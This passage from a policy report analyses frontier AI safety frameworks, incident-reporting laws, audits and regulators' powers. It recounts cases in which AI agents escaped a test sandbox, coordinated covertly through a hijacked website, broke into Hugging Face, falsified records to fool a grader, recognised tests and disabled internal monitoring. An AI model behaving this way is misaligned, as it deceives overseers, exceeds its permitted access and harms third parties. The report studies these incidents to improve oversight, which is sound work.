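| **Release** | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards beforehand | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin |
| **Internal use** | Describe how the company manages the risk | Assess risk throughout the model's life, though the AI Act exempts research before a model reaches the market |
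| **People** | Describe internal governance | Assign four specified responsibilities |
| **Who sees it** | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to reduce risk |
| **Changes** | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Send the updated framework to the AI Office within five business days |

Under California's law, the public can see a developer's risk threshold, but the state has no obvious way to reject one that is too weak. In the EU, the AI Office can challenge a weak threshold, though the public may never see it. The EU's approach seems better for controlling risk, because publishing a threshold does not protect people if it is set too high.

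The EU chapter is also much clearer about people. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities and describe the allocation in their frameworks:

- **Oversight** means supervising the company's whole approach to systemic risk. A board committee would usually do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks of particular models and the response to serious incidents. The head of research might do this.
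- **Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking their work. A chief risk officer could do this, but not someone who also runs research or product development.
- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the arrangements work. This is a job for internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The separation is useful because a head of research who wants to launch a model should not be the only person judging whether its test results are alarming.

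### Where frameworks are weak

A risk threshold based on a test score is unreliable if the test is flawed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The set included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. If all 198 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 78%, and no model could reach a threshold of 80%, however dangerous it was.

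Models can also recognise tests, as Apollo found with Astra, and work out how to fool the grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes ExploitGym agents that had read the research paper about the test and expected the grader to check whether they had obtained the answer legitimately. The agents put great effort into getting round this check, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully falsified actions, all on a small scale. If a model can alter the record of its own test, the developer needs a second record that the model can't access.

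Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows this, but the company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

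Companies also revise their frameworks shortly before a release. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework the day before it released o3, and the new version no longer tracked persuasion as a risk. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security standard had to protect against, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Either change might have been justified, but the timing makes it hard to tell. SB 53 would still allow a developer to relax a rule the day before a launch and publish its reasons four weeks later.

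Developers have decent reasons for wanting flexible thresholds. They write them before they know which abilities will matter or how to measure them, so a fixed rule might delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. A developer that pauses while others continue may also achieve little. If a rival releases an equally capable model a month later, the public faces the risk anyway, and the developer that paused has lost money it could have spent on safety.

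Uncertainty about thresholds is a good reason to revise them, but not to revise them in the week of a launch. The argument for relaxing them when rivals are less careful is weaker, because every company can use it at once. If four companies each promise to be careful only while the others are, one careless release can lead all four to loosen their frameworks. Penalties for breaking a framework may make this worse by giving companies a reason to promise less. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting some minimum thresholds and requiring companies to announce publicly, before a release, any thresholds they have relaxed for it.

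### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in much the same way. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
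- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The EU's category of "serious incidents" is broader. It includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

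| | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **New York (from 1 January 2027)** | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Illinois (from 1 January 2027)** | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 24 hours, to police or a public safety authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
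| **EU code** | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

National Law Review advises developers to set up an internal procedure for escalating incidents, because the deadlines are strict. Suppose a developer learns at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has disabled its monitoring and attacked another company, and that the incident meets all four definitions. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, to the AI Office by Saturday and to California by 16 March. Preparing one report for Thursday and adding to it later would be simplest.

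The reports also differ in content. The Illinois form mainly records that an incident happened, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report under the EU code also includes the company's response and an analysis of the cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must add any related pattern it has noticed, such as near misses. A regulator could use that report to prevent the next incident.

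If a teenager dies after following a chatbot's advice, the EU code requires the developer to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The state laws would not normally require a report, because such a death fits none of their four categories.

An incident that does no measurable damage may have no clear reporting deadline anywhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant German website for two months and used it to exchange messages, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September 2026 and has also filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent it. Nothing was stolen, but regulators should hear about a company's failure to keep its agents off other people's websites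 before that failure leads to theft.

### The Hugging Face case

During the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI agents escaped an environment that should have isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. It dates the first message between supposedly isolated agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 5 July, security staff began investigating after agents overloaded an internal service, but the leaders responsible did not realise that the agents were communicating. The company fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing.

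Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. This was only two days after the alarm, which is fast, but about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw the behaviour. The EU's rules on risk ownership are meant to prevent cases like this, in which one team has information that the people managing the response need but don't have.

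In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased one. In an update on 28 July, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype that had been shut down, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would investigate the models' behaviour. It published its full technical report on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot".

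METR published its own report the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI, working with about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, often after reasoning that it was outside their task.

In July, OpenAI described the attack as agents stealing test answers. After the investigation, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and needed to make their cheating look legitimate. This affects the remedy, because locking away the answers would not have stopped agents that could already produce them.

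OpenAI originally planned two days of access, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage of the agents' project.

METR discloses several limits on its work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says they are often unreliable. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. METR's account of what the agents it investigated did still seems credible, because it had their own messages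 and reasoning. But the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the report can't settle whether the company should have acted in May.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for this, provided the investigators can also examine the company's response.

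### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complaining about the hack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both could be true, because a company reports to the Commission and not to members of parliament. If so, Benifei's complaint is about the Commission's silence, or about a law that keeps incident reports confidential.

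Whether the Act required a report is disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and that the reporting duty relates to models on the market. The model mainly responsible for the incident was never for sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already available in Europe. The Alliance's argument seems better for at least part of the incident, because OpenAI itself reports that Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Still, it would be strange for the Act to require a report only because a less capable model was also involved.

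Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office requested information from both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office included Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to Uuk, the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test how far the research exemption goes.

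KQED reported in July that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or was injured, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes this kind of test. It is now less certain that this exclusion applies, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and METR later found that agents had falsified their records. The state would still have to show that the falsification materially increased catastrophic risk.

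### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under consumer protection and public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The most damaging allegation about transparency, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested those figures, and much may depend on what each side counts as an incident.

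California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change the company's practices. One entity would have to commit 400 violations to owe the $1 million that a single breach of SB 53 can cost, so the orders probably matter more than the penalties. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint also cites OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Since that happened outside a test, it fits SB 53's category for deceptive models better than the Hugging Face attack does.

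OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published. Its complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. When KQED wrote in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and outsiders could not tell whether other companies' models had also escaped. If only companies that disclose such failures face lawsuits, the others have a reason to stay quiet. A legal duty to report escapes from testing, even those that injure nobody, would remove the advantage of staying quiet.

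## Auditing whether commitments were kept

California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents it acknowledged to investigators. An auditor with the company's incident log could check this by comparing each entry with what the company published.

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, which produce very different evidence:

| Activity | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
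|---|---|---|
| **Testing a model** | How one version behaved on particular inputs | Whether the company released that version or followed its own rules |
| **Examining procedures** | Whether the company did what it promised, when, and who approved it | Whether the promised measures work |
| **Certifying a management system** | Whether the company has a functioning process for managing AI risks | Whether a particular model is safe |
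| **Scoring public documents** | How much the company discloses | Whether the disclosures are true |

The main standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A certifier checks, among other things, that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model, so a certified company could release a chatbot that mishandles one in five messages about self-harm, provided it had assessed that risk and followed its own process for accepting it.

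Scores for public documents are weaker evidence because the scorers see only what the company chose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM points for inconsistent figures on hardware and training time, and Thorn's progress reports on child safety relied on the companies' own answers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough audit, in which outsiders use confidential information to check a company's claims and judge its practices against standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because a test of one model can miss poor security, bad decisions and models used only internally. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the model mainly responsible was never on sale.

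They also propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. At Level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential material and a broader look at the company. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4. Even a good audit today could therefore miss something the company deliberately hid.

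### Making a promise checkable

Many companies make promises like "We test for child safety before release." An auditor can't check that sentence, because a company that sent the model ten questions on the morning of the launch would have kept its word. The auditor first has to replace it with criteria that the company could fail. These are invented:

| Criterion | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|
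| **The company listed the harms to under-18s before testing began** | The dated list, with its editing history |
| **It tested the version it released, with the product's filters on** | Hashes of the tested and released weights; filter settings for both |
| **It ran at least 3,000 test conversations, 500 of them long** | The prompts, the replies and the grade for each |
| **It set the pass mark before it saw any results** | A signed document dated before the first test |
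| **It passed before launch, or the safety committee approved an exception** | Times of the tests and the launch; the committee's minutes |
| **It tested again after every change to the model or filters** | A log of changes to match against the log of tests |

Companies will find the pass mark the easiest criterion to evade, because a company that sets it after seeing its score can choose one it has already met. A company that scored 91%, for example, could set the mark at 90%.

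### The steps of an audit

1. **Fix the criteria.** The auditor and the company agree on the period and products that the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures, since a company will naturally prefer those on which it does well.
2. **Agree access.** The auditor may need test results, internal messages, records of decisions, interviews with staff and the model itself. The agreement should also settle who can see the findings and whether the company can delay them.
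3. **Gather evidence.** The auditor should take records directly from the company's systems where possible, because a folder prepared for the audit may leave out the awkward ones.
4. **Test the controls.** A document describing a filter doesn't show that anybody switched it on. The auditor can send a message that the filter should catch and see what happens.
5. **Report deviations.** The company gets a chance to correct factual errors but not to negotiate the conclusion.
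6. **Follow up.** The auditor returns to check that the company fixed the problems.

The report on deviations might read like this:

> The company changed the model or its filters 14 times between 1 March and 31 August. For 11 changes, we found complete test results from before the change went live. The company tested two others only after launch, and could not show us a test for the change on 9 June. The head of product approved both late tests, although company rules give that power only to the safety committee. We do not know whether the untested change harmed anyone. The company has agreed to block any launch without an attached test result. We will check this in January.

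Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a company's filters in August would lapse if the company replaced them in September.

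### What a sample can prove

A test with no failures sounds like proof of safety, but it only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that the auditor sends the model 3,000 representative requests and it handles them all correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

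If an auditor runs 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Over 100 million similar requests, a rate of 0.1% would produce 100,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. To lower the limit to 100 failures in 100 million requests, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

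The limit also depends on how many failures the grader notices in the replies. If the grader notices only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 200,000 failures.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but attackers look for requests that make the model fail and then repeat them. For example, one strange phrasing might always defeat the safeguard but occur in only one ordinary request in 10 million. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about one chance in 3,300 of including it. If someone posts the phrasing online and 50,000 people copy it, the safeguard will fail 50,000 times in a way the tests did not detect.

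Persistent attackers can also succeed without special phrasing. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. And if the model can detect that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes can, it may behave differently in the test than in real use, even when the test uses a random sample of real requests.

An auditor should report resistance to attack separately, and state the attackers' skill and tools and how long they spent. "Four specialists spent 80 hours and found three ways past the filter" is much more useful to a buyer than "no failures in 3,000 tests".

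Sampling works better for checking procedures. If a company has made 2,000 decisions about flagged accounts, an auditor can pick 59 at random. If all 59 followed the rules, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the decisions broke them. This works only if nobody has altered the files and the auditor picks them, since a company could choose only files that followed the rules.

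### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, lawmakers there removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to address opposition.

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models.

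Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require them to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. One compromise would be to keep the notes on the developer's premises in a form that the developer can't change.

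The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority;
- the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
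- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois SB 315 requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section", which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported them. That is a serious gap, given the dispute over how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. Two law firm articles, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, make the audit sound broader by describing it as an audit of compliance with the Act.

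The text requires the developer to send the state only the redacted version of the audit report, though Cooley writes that it must give the state the report. The developer can keep its redactions even when officials ask to see the report, so regulators may know less than the auditor about the most sensitive findings.

The audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could get an excellent report. The audit is still useful, because the public currently can't tell whether a company follows even its own rules. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, which seems sensible because a company that discovers in 2027 that it keeps no record of its test versions can still fix the problem in time.

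Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to consider how legal privilege applies. If developers then send bad news only to their lawyers, auditors will see less of it. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but some companies might prefer that to a damaging report.

### Certified verifiers and evaluators inside laboratories

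The Illinois Act requires competent auditors but sets up no system for approving them. California has started with approval through SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. These organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

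The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so developers' auditors do not have to be certified under it. Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that businesses looking for an outside assessor will have a better idea of their options. An earlier version of AB 1405 also set minimum standards for audits under any state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

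Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should place evaluators inside the leading laboratories (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place evaluators there and have the state assign them.

| | Illinois audit | California SB 813 | California AB 1 |
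|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; certification by 2028 | Bill |
| **Who must be examined** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| **Who chooses the examiner** | The developer | The developer | The state |
| **Timing** | Once a year | When a developer asks | Evaluators work inside the company |

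According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), SB 53 may not cover losses of control like those of the summer, but AB 1 would. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally, not only before releasing it.

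The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that a revenue test misses. AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill.

The strongest argument for embedded evaluators is that they can investigate problems sooner than annual auditors. OpenAI staff noticed agents sending each other messages in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. An embedded evaluator could have asked about the messages that month, if staff had passed on what they saw, while an annual auditor might have read about them the following winter.

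An evaluator who works beside the same people for years may come to share their view of what is normal, so the state should rotate evaluators regularly. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, expects critics to call it a gift to the big laboratories. He replies that its meaningful restrictions fall only on those laboratories and would put them at a disadvantage. He seems right about the burden, but a bill that burdens large companies can still leave them with too much influence over their evaluators.

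Newsweek reports that some of the California bill's testing requirements could also conflict with the draft federal law that would suspend state rules on model development.

### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act without a developer's invitation. It can demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as Yicai reports. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with many European customers, losing that access may be a greater threat than a fine of 3% of turnover.

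The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

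The Commission has not named the recipients. It confirmed only that it had written to more than 30 companies, which are in the US, Europe and Asia according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv more about the questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

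- how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor use after release.

The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. It did not send the safety questions to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some.

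Companies must answer the letters, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission then sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but it had not opened one by early December.

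Outsiders can also prompt the Commission to act. It has opened channels for whistleblower reports and for complaints from the public and from firms that build products on other companies' models. A firm building a tutoring chatbot, for example, can now complain if it can't get the documentation it needs. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June, can issue an alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

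These powers go well beyond anything in Illinois, but the public sees much less of the result. An Illinois developer has to publish at least a redacted report, while in Europe only the Commission and the companies can tell which companies answered well.

### What outside examiners have been allowed to see

Until regulators use these powers, outside examiners need a developer's consent to look beyond its public products. Brundage and colleagues describe individual contracts that the public rarely sees, under which developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

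OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to examine GPT-5 in 2025. METR could use the model several weeks before release and read its written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR had examined. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text, and METR had to take the company's answers about training largely on trust.

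Apollo Research had only three days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and declined to treat its reassuring results as substantial evidence. More auditors should be willing to report that their results are inconclusive.

Rival laboratories can also examine each other. They have plenty of expertise and little reason to flatter a competitor. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, and Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. But the two companies tested only the models and did not audit each other's procedures for deciding whether to release them.

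Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen version through ordinary accounts, so it learned about the delay in parental alerts only when OpenAI told it. An auditor with access to the alert system's settings could have found the delay directly.

The Hugging Face investigation gave METR much deeper access to internal records but raised the hardest questions about independence. The investigators used free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, although a version of Sol had taken part in the attack. The Next Web reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human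 time".

Investigators could reduce this problem by having another company's model read the same transcripts and checking a random sample of the disagreements by hand. That would cost more, but the largest developers can afford it. The credits were worth about $400,000, excluding staff time. That is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue at which Illinois will require audits.

### Can the auditors be trusted?

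An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The Illinois Act prevents a developer from paying for a favourable result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. The Act also doesn't clearly prevent an auditor from selling the same company other services.

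A small market makes auditors more dependent on each client. If eight large developers share four auditors equally, an auditor that loses one client loses half its audit business. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after Enron for auditors of company accounts.

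These proposals are sensible, but they leave the developer paying the auditor it chose. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act. It could collect the auditors' pay in the same way and assign the auditors itself, so that a developer would gain nothing by looking for a lenient one.

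Expertise is harder to create by law. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, or move between those companies, research groups and government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, lists several such moves among its own contributors. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how difficult it would be to staff an audit profession with people who have no ties to the industry, though they don't show that the report is biased. Long waiting periods between jobs would improve independence but shrink an already small pool of experts.

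One way to ease the shortage of experts is to use them only where they are essential. An experienced auditor with access to the logs can check whether a company tested the version it released without being a specialist in neural networks. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations combine their skills, so an accountancy firm could examine the records while a research group tests the model.

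Auditors also lack agreed standards. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but are only beginning to develop for frontier AI. Two auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether its tests for cyberattack capability were adequate, with no rule to settle the disagreement. Johnson reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators.

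Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench methods that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They defend SB 53 as a way to manage this dilemma because it lets companies design their own risk management and makes them disclose evidence that government can check. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and companies. That need is considerable because SB 53 requires companies to publish a great deal but doesn't require independent verification.

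The lack of standards is a good reason not to write detailed pass marks into law yet, but a much weaker reason to delay audits, because auditors can start by checking developers against their own promises. An auditor can find out whether a company tested the version it released, or how many entries its incident log has, without an agreed benchmark.
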